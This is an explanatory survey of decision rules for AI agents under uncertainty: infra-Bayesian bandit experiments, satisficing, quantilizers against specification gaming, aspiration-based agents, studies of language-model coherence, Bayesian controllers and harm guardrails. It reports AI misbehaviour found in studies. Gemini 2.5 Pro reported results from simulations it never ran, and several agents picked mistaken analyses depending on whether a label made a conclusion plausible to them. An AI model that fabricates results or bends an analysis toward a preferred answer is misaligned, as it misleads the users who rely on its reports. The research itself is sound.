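The paper that tested Newcomb's problem also compared the two kinds of agent on a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents had to learn which was which. The safe world had no trap, but in the risky world the arm that gave rewards more often also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run had 100 pulls. A pull of the trapped arm was therefore worth 9.6 less,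 on average, than a pull of the other.

Both agents used ordinary probabilities to learn which arm gave a reward more often. The Bayesian also had a prior for whether the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian had no such prior and guarded against the worse case. The table gives each agent's median regret, measured here against the best policy for someone who knows whether the world is risky.

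| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Greedy Bayesian | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

With the badly wrong prior, the Bayesian typically pulled the trapped arm more than 60 times and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian. A Bayesian that used Thompson sampling did only slightly better, with a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian avoided the better arm almost every time and lost reward as a result, but it had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian had one in 1.5% of runs.

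The middle row is weaker evidence for worst-case reasoning than it looks, because a less extreme prior would also have protected the Bayesian. Once the Bayesian knows which arm pays more often, it gains 0.4 per pull by choosing that arm in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. The expected gain and loss are equal when the probability of a risky world is 4%. A Bayesian that started at 5% would therefore have been cautious, even though 5% is also far from 99%. The experiment still shows that a designer who can't judge whether the risk is above or below 4% has a reason to prefer the cautious agent, if a catastrophe matters much more than a steady small loss.

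### Does the adversary hide a prior?

A worst-case reasoner often makes the same choices as a Bayesian with a particular prior, even though its designers don't seem to have to choose one. When the odds of the two slot machines change unpredictably within known ranges, the infra-Bayesian picks the one with a guaranteed 0.4. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* notes that a Bayesian that treats all values in each range as equally likely makes the same choice. The Bayesian agents that did worse in that test had each put all their probability on one extreme case.

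The minimax theorem from game theory generalizes this connection. If an agent can randomize, then under mild conditions the plan with the highest lower expectation is also a best plan under some single distribution in the credal set, called the least favourable one. A Bayesian who believed that distribution could therefore choose the same plan as an infra-Bayesian. But the least favourable distribution depends on the agent's options and goals, so it isn't a prior in the usual sense. This is why no single prior can reproduce the choices of someone who avoids bets with unknown odds on Ellsberg's urn.

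Designers still have to decide what belongs in the set, though they don't have to assign weights within it. If they let Murphy destroy the robot on the footbridge but not on the detour, the robot takes the detour. If they let Murphy destroy it on either route, both are worth −100 in the worst case, and the rule gives the robot no reason to prefer one. So designers have to decide that a collapsing bridge is a serious possibility and a meteor strike on the detour is not, which is hard to do without some idea of how probable each is.

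### How detailed must the hypotheses be?

Infra-Bayesianism still requires a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need only describe part of the world, which makes it much easier to find than a complete description. Sceptics suspect that an agent would need unfeasibly detailed hypotheses to act well, which would leave it little better off than a Bayesian.

A vague hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it guarantees less. For example, the hypothesis that the bridge holds at least 95% of the time still lets Murphy arrange thieves, floods and flat batteries. To get a useful guarantee for a whole delivery, the designers must limit what Murphy can do at every stage, and each limit is one more claim that could be false. Adding more specific hypotheses also makes the agent less pessimistic, as in the example of the two arms, so answering the complaint about excessive caution strengthens the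 complaint about detail, and vice versa.

In the example of the bridge with the missing bolts, conditioning made the robot almost certain that the bridge was sound, although neither of its hypotheses fitted the 40 alarms in 100 readings. Kosoy's algorithm checks each hypothesis against the average outcome, and a robot that did the same would reject both. It would then need another hypothesis to fall back on, such as "the detour is safe, and anything may happen on the bridge". That hypothesis allows for any fault on the bridge, so the designers could have included it without foreseeing the missing bolts. It is useful only because they knew enough about the detour to be confident that it was safe.

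## Is it better to aim for good enough than for the best?

Under most decision rules, even cautious ones, an agent chooses the act that scores highest on some measure, such as expected utility or worst-case outcome. In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that a decision-maker could instead look for an option that is good enough, which he later called satisficing. People now use the word for two other ideas as well, and each of the three needs its own argument. The second idea is to choose the option that stays acceptable even if one's model is wrong. The third is to build AI systems that deliberately don't maximize, because the highest-scoring plan may be dangerous.

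### When to stop searching

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, describe Simon's procedure, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, searches until it finds an option that meets it, and adjusts the level if nothing turns up within a fixed time. A robot looking for somewhere to park might look for a space within 50 metres of the customer and, if it finds none in five minutes, accept one within 100 metres. It needs no list of spaces and no probabilities. Similarly, nearly all online used-car dealers start with a high price and cut it at regular intervals until the car sells.

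Satisficing can even be the optimal rule. Suppose a manager interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The manager has the best chance of hiring the best candidate by rejecting the first 37% and then taking the first one better than all of those. But finding the 37% figure required solving an optimization problem.

After reviewing more than 60 years of research, Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing is usually worse than optimizing if the agent knows all the options and their probabilities. If the agent can't list every possible state, or can't compute the best act, satisficing often does as well as or better than more complex methods. In one study they describe, a simple rule classified new business ventures as promising or unpromising by counting their good and bad features and comparing the counts with a threshold. Its accuracy was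 83%, compared with 79% for a linear statistical model.

Another study concerned investment. The economist Harry Markowitz devised a method that estimates how each asset performs and how the assets move together, then computes the best mix. With 25 assets, this method would need about 250 years of stock data to beat simply dividing the money equally. Equal division involves no search and no aspiration level, so it isn't satisficing, as Artinger and colleagues point out. But it does well for the same reason as many satisficing rules, which is that a prediction's expected squared error has three parts:

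error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample of data to another. Leaving out noise, a method's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. A simple rule with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 therefore has an error of 5, while a complex model with no bias and a variance of 9 has an error of 9. With ten times as much data, the variances would typically fall to about a tenth, so the simple rule's error would be about 4.1 and the complex model's about 0.9. In tests on 63 datasets, the advantage of simple rules vanished as the samples grew.

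Some of the evidence is also disputed. Many marketing managers assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for a certain time won't buy again. Artinger and colleagues report that this rule was the best single forecasting method across 60 datasets. But *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts* tested four kinds of customer forecast and found that statistical models outperformed the simple rules.

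These studies support simple methods when data are scarce, but they are weaker evidence against Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian can also accept some bias to reduce variance, by using a strong prior. Artinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument from bias and variance assumes that future cases come from the same stable source as past ones, so we can't learn from it how a satisficer would cope with a possibility it had never considered.

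### An aspiration level can act as a prior

A satisficing agent may not avoid the problem of choosing a prior either. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. If it has tried option i in n of its N trials, with an average reward of r, and its aspiration level is S, it gives the option the value

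value = (n/N) × (r − S)

and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the delivery robot has made ten trips, eight by the main road with an average reward of 0.5 and two by the canal path with an average of 0.3. If its aspiration level is 0.4, the main road has a value of 0.08 and the path −0.02, so it stays on the main road. If the level is 0.6, both routes fall short, with values of −0.08 and −0.06, and the robot tries the path again.

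Adding S to every value doesn't change the choice, and it turns the formula into a weighted average of the aspiration level and the observed rewards. For the path, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. A Bayesian would get the same estimate from a prior worth eight imaginary trips with an average reward of 0.6, so the aspiration level works like the mean of a prior. The agent isn't strictly Bayesian, though, because the number of imaginary trips grows while it neglects an option. Its estimate for that option then drifts back towards the aspiration level.

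Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options. When they set a target that no option could reach, the agent never settled on one, and its regret grew in proportion to time. Its regret was lower if it could reduce the target in response to evidence. It also did well with a fixed target halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, but designers would have to know those averages to set that target.

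### Acceptable under the widest range of models

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes "robust satisficing" for decisions without reliable probabilities. The agent first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory makes this precise. The agent starts from its best estimate, works out how wrong that estimate could be before each option stopped being acceptable, and chooses the option that tolerates the largest error. Maximin instead fixes the range of error and picks the option with the best guaranteed result.

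After the crack detector stays silent, the robot at the footbridge estimates a 2.4% probability that the bridge is weak. Crossing has an expected utility of 10 − 110p, where p is the true probability that the bridge is weak, and the detour has a utility of 4.

| Lowest acceptable utility | Crossing is acceptable | The detour is acceptable | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | if p is at most 6.4% | always | Detour |
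| 6 | if p is at most 3.6% | never | Cross |

A higher standard leads the robot to choose the risky option, because only that option can meet it. The method also measures error from the robot's estimate. If that estimate is little better than a guess, an option that is acceptable for values near it may still fail at the true value.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, assess robust satisficing as used in Robust Decision Making, a planning method from the American research organization RAND. Analysts simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two, starting from 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

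Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether "the widest range" of futures implicitly relies on a probability distribution. On the robot's 12-kilometre trip, arriving within 90 minutes covered half of the possible durations but two-thirds of the possible speeds. The robot must choose a scale to measure how wide an acceptable range is, much as a Bayesian must choose a prior. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer.

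They also ask why an agent that wants robustness should satisfice rather than pick the option that is best under the most models. In defence of satisficing, they compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose 40% of the robot's models rank the bridge first, 35% a ferry and 25% the detour. Counting first places would select the bridge, even though it is a disaster under every model that doesn't rank it first. Approval voting would select the detour because it is acceptable under every model.

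Robust satisficing might also help with unforeseen possibilities, because an option that is acceptable in every future the agent has considered may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in the others. Mogensen and Thorstad mention this argument without endorsing it. It works if unforeseen dangers resemble the foreseen ones. A robot that takes the detour because the bridge might be cracked also avoids the missing bolts, but it is not protected from an unforeseen danger on the detour.

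### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers have a different reason to avoid maximizing. An AI system's stated goal may leave out something its designers care about, and the plan that scores highest may exploit the omission. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market whether or not this causes a crash.

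An agent told to earn "at least a million dollars" might still cause a crash, because that could meet the target. It could also meet the target by building another agent that maximizes profit. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor therefore proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted "base distribution" of actions, such as the actions people would take in the same situation.

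Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, until these make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to D. To make the probabilities add up to 1 again, it divides them by q. An action that makes the cut therefore has probability D(a)/q, one that doesn't has probability zero, and one on the borderline may fall in between. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability for an action, then for every action

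Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If people would cause some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will cause it at most one time in ten thousand. An agent that draws 100 actions from the base distribution and takes the one with the highest score has the same guarantee, because it can't take an action it hasn't drawn.

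The bound doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, which is an advantage in a large world. Conditioning made the robot almost certain that the bridge with the missing bolts was sound. Suppose human couriers can see the gaps and cross this bridge only once in 1,000 trips. A quantilizer that uses their choices as its base distribution, with q = 0.1, will cross at most once in 100 trips, however sure it is that crossing is best.

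But quantilization depends on a good base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Checking one can take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that an action sampled from it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, designers would need about three million samples without a disaster. Human behavior also changes. MIRI's answer to the worry that a quantilizer might build a maximizer is that it won't if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But people now routinely hand tasks to AI agents, so building one may not be bizarre under a base distribution that copies what people do.

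*Embedded Agency* also cautions that designers can keep lowering q to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. With q at one in a million, the bound would allow the one-in-a-million disaster to happen every time. The bound also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, it can be up to ten times as likely as a person to take a given action, but up to 100,000 times as likely to take a given sequence of five. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, but then the agent has to choose its whole plan before it acts.

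*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that how well quantilizing works also depends on how the stated goal is wrong. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the goal may overrate actions by any amount but can underrate them only to a limited extent. If it can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only pure imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. In that case, large hidden benefits from some actions may offset the hidden harms of others, so that the base distribution looks safe on average, and the quantilizer may select the harmful actions.

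Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed goals, using recordings of human players as the base distribution. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward, so an agent that maximized the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than simple imitation of the players in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee.

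### Aiming at a target

A quantilizer still prefers higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) instead describes an agent that has a target for the expected total of some quantity and no reason to exceed it. With a target of four parcels, such an agent aims to deliver four on average, whereas a satisficer told to deliver at least four might try to deliver 400.

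The agent first works backwards through its model to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action. Suppose the robot can take a path with a gate that is open half the time. If the gate is open, the robot can deliver between 4 and 8 parcels, and if it is shut, between 0 and 4. The path's expected total can therefore be anywhere from 2 to 6, and the target of 4 is halfway between them.

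When the robot reaches the gate, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range. In symbols, if an action's range runs from L to H and the target is E, the new target in a state with the range L′ to H′ is

E′ = L′ + (E − L)/(H − L) × (H′ − L′)

The new target is 6 if the gate is open and 2 if it is shut. These average 4, so the original target still holds. Suppose the gate is open and the robot can choose delivery rounds of 4, 5 or 8 parcels. It can meet its target of 6 by choosing 5 with probability 2/3 and 8 with probability 1/3, or by choosing 4 and 8 with equal probability. Because several choices meet the target, designers can add safety criteria to decide between them.

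An agent may need more than a target for an expected total, since that total can hide extremes. An agent asked to deliver four parcels on average could toss a coin and deliver either none or eight. Dima and colleagues also allow targets for several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. The achievable totals then form a complicated shape in several dimensions. The algorithm approximates this shape with a simpler one whose corners are the results of a few reference plans. At each step, it shifts and shrinks the target region to fit inside the simpler shape.

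They prove that the agent will meet any target that this method can reach, provided its model is right and has finitely many states, none of which it can visit twice. The agent can check in advance whether a target is achievable, which should prevent the endless search in the simulations by Shinriki and colleagues. But this check relies on its model. If the model leaves out floods, the robot may accept a target it can't meet, or meet it by a dangerous route. Aspirations give the agent less reason to choose extreme plans, but it still needs probabilities for what will happen, and someone has to choose the target.

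### Is the loss of performance worth it?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that making agents optimize less strongly would have a "significant performance cost", because it restricts all their planning and execution, and that the gain in safety probably wouldn't justify this. The paper is more favourable to myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a time limit. Such training has stopped some language-model agents from exploiting flaws in their goals over several steps, though it also reduces performance.

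MIRI describes a possible way to reduce this drawback. Designers could require a quantilizer to have a low impact only in a particular domain and leave it freer elsewhere. The delivery robot might quantilize when deciding whether to cross a bridge but maximize when deciding how to stack its parcels. But the designers would have to know in advance which decisions are dangerous, which is hard in a large world.

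The loss also depends on the task, because the bound on rare disasters also limits rare successes. Suppose a mathematician working on 3-SAT has one chance in a billion of finding an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A quantilizer based on such mathematicians, with q = 0.01, would have at most one chance in ten million. For the delivery robot, the loss may be only a few minutes, since couriers already know most of the good routes.

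## Do today's AI agents reason as Bayesians?

Most AI agents now run on large language models, which developers train to predict text and then to carry out tasks. Nobody gives such an agent an explicit prior or programs it to condition on evidence. But it could still behave like a Bayesian, so researchers test it from the outside, by checking whether:

- the probabilities it states obey the axioms of probability
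- its beliefs stay the same on average when it learns nothing new
- new evidence changes its beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule requires
- its choices maximize expected utility, given those beliefs

An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. Many of the results come from small or old models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Coherence within and between conversations

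Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three language models for the probabilities of future events and checked whether a bookie could make a Dutch book against the models. One question was whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A model is open to a Dutch book if its probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 1, if it considers a score of at least 95% more likely than a score of at least 90%, or if it gives different probabilities for two wordings of the same question. The researchers tested for each kind of mistake in ten scenarios.

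When the models answered each question in a fresh chat, their answers allowed Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and kind of mistake. When they answered all the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open model. These models seem able to apply the rules when they can see their earlier answers. But an agent may spread a long task over many conversations, and a bookie could then profit by betting with the agent separately in each one.

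### Beliefs that drift

If a Bayesian agent could predict that its belief was going to rise, it should have raised it already. Its expected future belief therefore equals its present belief, which mathematicians call the martingale property. If θ_n is the agent's belief after n observations, then

E[θ_(n+k) | the first n observations] = θ_n

For example, the delivery robot gives "weak" a probability of 10% before it uses its crack detector. It expects an alarm with probability 0.17, which would raise "weak" to 47%, and silence with probability 0.83, which would lower it to 2.4%. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.024, the original 10%.

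According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested this property in 2024, found that language models violated it in simple artificial tasks, and concluded that the models were not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues instead used ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers included in its context. Those answers add no new facts about the question, so a Bayesian model's forecast may change within a single run, but its average over many runs should be the same for the tenth answer as for the first.

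The average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The researchers reduced the drift by starting each run with a few answers from separate chats, or by training the model to match its own later forecasts.

A settled forecast can still be wrong. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when it answered once, but only 50% when the researchers took its most frequent answer from long runs. Adding five starting answers brought its accuracy back to 78%. A forecaster that never changed its forecasts would also pass the martingale test, however bad they were. Kim and colleagues tested only two models, both small by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

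### Updating in a small world

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update. They invented worlds of fictional proteins so that the models could not rely on memory. Each world had eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The models received a prior and all the information needed to work out the likelihoods, then chose experiments and stated new probabilities after each result.

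Without written reasoning, all five open models were far from the correct posterior. They gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did after choosing its own experiments. The three models that could also reason in writing came close to the correct posterior when they did so before answering, and Gemma 4 31B then identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian.

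In a harder version, no simple formula gave the likelihoods, so they had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could use Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

The protein task is a small world, because the models knew that the list of classes was complete. The researchers also had models guess an animal by asking 20 yes-or-no questions, without a complete list of animals. Every round, the system dropped some animals from its shortlist and added others, although conditioning never allows additions. Nobody could calculate a correct posterior for this game, so the researchers compared each model's beliefs with its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Written reasoning helped here too, but even Gemma 4 31B was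 mostly consistent only for up to ten questions.

Updating can also get worse as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one game, the opponent was one of two types, and the model knew how often each type played each action. If the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, then each time the opponent plays A, the model should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25.

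The researchers asked the models for their beliefs and also estimated those beliefs with probes. Probes are simple programs trained to read a hidden fact, such as the opponent's type, from a model's internal activity. At first the probed beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but by the tenth round the correlation between the actual and required changes was less than half its initial value. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, the correlation fell that far by the third turn.

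The changes in Llama's beliefs were mostly in the right direction but became too small. A change half the required size on a logarithmic scale, for example, would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25. Learning slowly can help an agent whose hypotheses are all false, but here one of the two was true, so the model was not making full use of the evidence.

### The same data with different labels

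*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested the four most recent models in these studies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models analysed data as agents that could write and run code. In one task, they had to decide from 20,000 artificial medical records whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X", but kept the numbers the same. Other tasks were about election fraud in the United States or Venezuela, and about a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a Turkish attack on Cyprus. The study had 1,800 runs in total.

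Yang had already measured which claims each agent found more plausible. In all three subjects, the agents said "yes" more often when the label made the claim more plausible to them. GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in every run about alcohol but only 12% of runs about the vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception, since the label hardly affected its yes-or-no conclusions in the medical and military tasks, though it did affect them in the election task.

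A Bayesian can also reach different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the records favour "harmful" by 10 to 1. An agent that was 80% confident that alcohol is harmful should become about 98% confident, and if it was 5% confident that the vaccine is harmful, it should become about 34% confident. But a Bayesian should not choose its method of analysis based on whether it likes the result.

To test for this, Yang made two versions of the medical data, one in which the exposure was harmful and one in which it had no effect. Both included follow-up visits and medication recorded after the exposure. Adjusting for these hid the harm in the first version and made the exposure falsely appear harmful in the second. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent based its answer on this mistaken adjustment.

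| Agent | Harmful: alcohol | Harmful: vaccine | No effect: alcohol | No effect: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often with the vaccine in the version of the data where it hid harm, and more often with alcohol in the version where it created apparent harm. Claude made the mistake mainly when it hid harm from the vaccine. In that version, Claude also ran about four times as many commands after fitting the correct model when the label was "vaccine" as when it was "alcohol". An honest belief that follow-up visits play a different role for vaccines than for alcohol would not explain these error patterns, because an agent with that belief would make the mistake more often with the same label in both versions.

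Yang reasonably calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. Clearer instructions helped. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, its share of "harmful" conclusions about the vaccine rose from 12% to 46%. The agents worked alone on artificial data, and a knowledgeable user might have caught the error. But a user who asks what a dataset shows may not want the agent's prior mixed in, and can't tell from the final answer how much the prior contributed.

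### From beliefs to choices

An agent with good beliefs can still choose badly. In the two-action games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, a program that played the best reply to the beliefs the probes found would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B got only 34% of the way from random play to the best possible play. Acting on the beliefs in its internal activity would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

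Part of the trouble was a bias toward the letter A. The models often put more than 90% probability on A when it was the best reply, but they were much less reliable when B was best. Telling the models what the probes had found changed their choices but did not consistently improve them.

A probe may find information that a model contains but doesn't use. The prompts also asked for only the action, which left no room for the written reasoning that helped in the protein task. In a test of GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and choices largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

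Written reasoning also makes choices more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models violated axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity, less often when they reasoned first. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, switched from a sure payment to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But when the prompt told it to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled. It is hard to attribute a fixed utility function to a model whose attitude to risk changes so much with its instructions.

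Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures consistency on a scale instead of marking choices right or wrong. The method assumes that an agent picks act a with probability

P(a) = exp(α × EU(a)) / Σ exp(α × EU(b))

where EU is expected utility, the sum runs over all the available acts, and α measures how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility. If α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, it almost always picks the best act.

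Helzner applied the method to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at several settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. When GPT-4o chose among bets on urns, its estimated α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. For two bets that differ by 0.02 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, that drop lowers the chance of picking the better one from about 90% to 74%. GPT-4o showed a similar decline when it sorted insurance claims. The results for Claude were inconclusive, and in the insurance task the study could not have reliably detected even a decline as large as GPT-4o's.

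### Known and unknown odds

Tak and colleagues offered models a choice like the one in Ellsberg's two-urn experiment. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unknown mixture. A red ball from either urn won the same prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. The models were small or older open ones, including Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 7B. One version of OLMo mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference.

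This result is consistent with Bayesian theory. A Bayesian that gives red a probability of one half in the unknown urn is indifferent between the two bets, so it can always choose the known urn to break the tie. A Bayesian that gives red a lower probability in the unknown urn would prefer the known one. To rule out these explanations, researchers would need to let the models bet on black too, and pay slightly more for a win from the unknown urn. A model that still chose the known urn for both colours would not fit any single prior.

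Helzner's urns don't settle the question either. Some had ambiguous contents, but the method estimates a model's beliefs and its consistency from the same choices. If a model avoids an ambiguous urn, the method can attribute this to pessimistic beliefs or random error, so Helzner draws no conclusion about attitudes to ambiguity.

### A Bayesian layer above the models

*Position* proposes a Bayesian controller rather than Bayesian models. The controller is a layer that decides which model or tool to call, when to stop and when to ask a person. It keeps probabilities for a few facts that matter to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each message from a model as a noisy measurement, like a reading from the robot's crack detector.

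If r(y) is the controller's probability for a possible outcome y, and z is a message from model i, the update is

new r(y) ∝ r(y) × p_i(z | y)^(α_i)

Here p_i(z | y) is the probability that the model sends that message if the outcome is y. Developers can estimate this probability from past tasks. The exponent α_i works like a learning rate, and a low value gives less weight to an unreliable source. It is unrelated to Helzner's α.

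Suppose the controller gives the code a 60% chance of passing its tests. A reviewing model approves 90% of the code that would pass and 30% of the code that would fail, so one approval raises the probability to about 82%. Suppose also that releasing the code is worth 10 if it would pass and −20 if it would fail, and not releasing it is worth 0. Running the tests first would avoid an expected loss of 0.18 × 20, or about 3.6, so the controller should run them if doing so lowers the payoff by 2.

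Suppose the same model reviews the code a second time and approves it again. If the controller treats this as independent evidence, its probability rises to 93%, the expected loss falls to about 1.4, and it skips the tests. But the model may have repeated its first mistake. With an exponent of 0.5 for the second review, the probability rises only to 89%, the expected loss is about 2.3, and the controller still runs the tests. *Position* warns about this kind of double counting and recommends low exponents, regular checks against real outcomes, and asking a person when the evidence is fragile.

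*Position* also considers the view that ordinary prompting is enough. It grants that prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks and that there is little evidence that agents fail for lack of an explicit Bayesian layer. It argues for the layer on long tasks, where uncertainty builds up and the system has to weigh the cost of more information against the risk of acting without it. The paper offers examples and design patterns but no experiment that compares such a layer with the alternatives.

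The other studies give the proposal mixed support. Filbry and colleagues found that modern reasoning models could update on their own about as well as a system that fixed much of the probability model in advance. The researchers still recommend keeping an explicit record of beliefs, because the models contradict themselves across conversations. Results from games suggest that a separate program might also convert beliefs into choices more reliably than some models do, at least when the program knows the payoffs.

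### Does the controller face a small world?

A controller that picks from a fixed set of tools may be close to Savage's setting. It can list its acts, their costs and the possible results, and it can learn from thousands of past calls how reliable each tool is. But a supplier may update a model overnight and make the old records misleading, so the controller has to keep checking them.

"Passes the tests" and "fails the tests" also cover every case, so no outcome can fall outside the controller's list. But the list leaves out differences that matter. Code that passes every test might still delete a customer's files, and the value of "passes" depends on how often that happens. This is Savage's small-world problem, in which the outcomes of a small world are really gambles in a larger one.

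Another example in *Position* is a controller that investigates why a computer service has failed. It considers a memory leak, a timing error in the code, and a change in an outside service. If the real cause is an expired security certificate, conditioning on more evidence will not find it, because it is not one of the causes considered. The controller may become confident in whichever of the three fits the messages least badly, as the robot did at the bridge with the missing bolts. Having it ask a person when no cause becomes probable would not prevent this, because one of the wrong causes might become probable.

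On an open-ended task, such as keeping the service running for a year, nobody can list the possible causes in advance. A language model could propose new ones, as one did in the system that learned to play games without instructions. The controller would need a way to notice when its current list fits the evidence badly and a rule for assigning a probability to each new cause, but Bayes' rule supplies neither.

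## What changes for AI alignment if advanced agents are, or are not, Bayesian?

A controller that overlooks an expired certificate may keep a service offline for a day. Similar oversights matter more when people rely on an AI system's probabilities to keep the system safe. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want. Some of their proposals use probabilities to block dangerous actions, and others rely on an agent's uncertainty to make it accept correction.

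### Blocking actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

One proposal is a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and rejects the action if that probability is too high. The usual Bayesian estimate averages the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the probability it gives can't be higher than this estimate.

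Their method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps theory i if

P(i | data) ≥ α × (total posterior probability of i and the theories ranked above it)

Designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1. If the true theory has prior probability P* and α is below δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

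The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. The true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. Unless that happens, the posterior stays above α, so the method keeps the true theory.

At the footbridge, a silent reading lowers the probability of "weak" to 2.4%. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps "weak", which predicts the loss of the robot, so it forbids crossing. With α = 0.05, it drops "weak" and lets the robot cross. The chance that the guarantee ever fails is at most α/P*, where P* is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. If the bridge is weak, P* is 10%, so the limit is 10% for α = 0.01 and 50% for α = 0.05.

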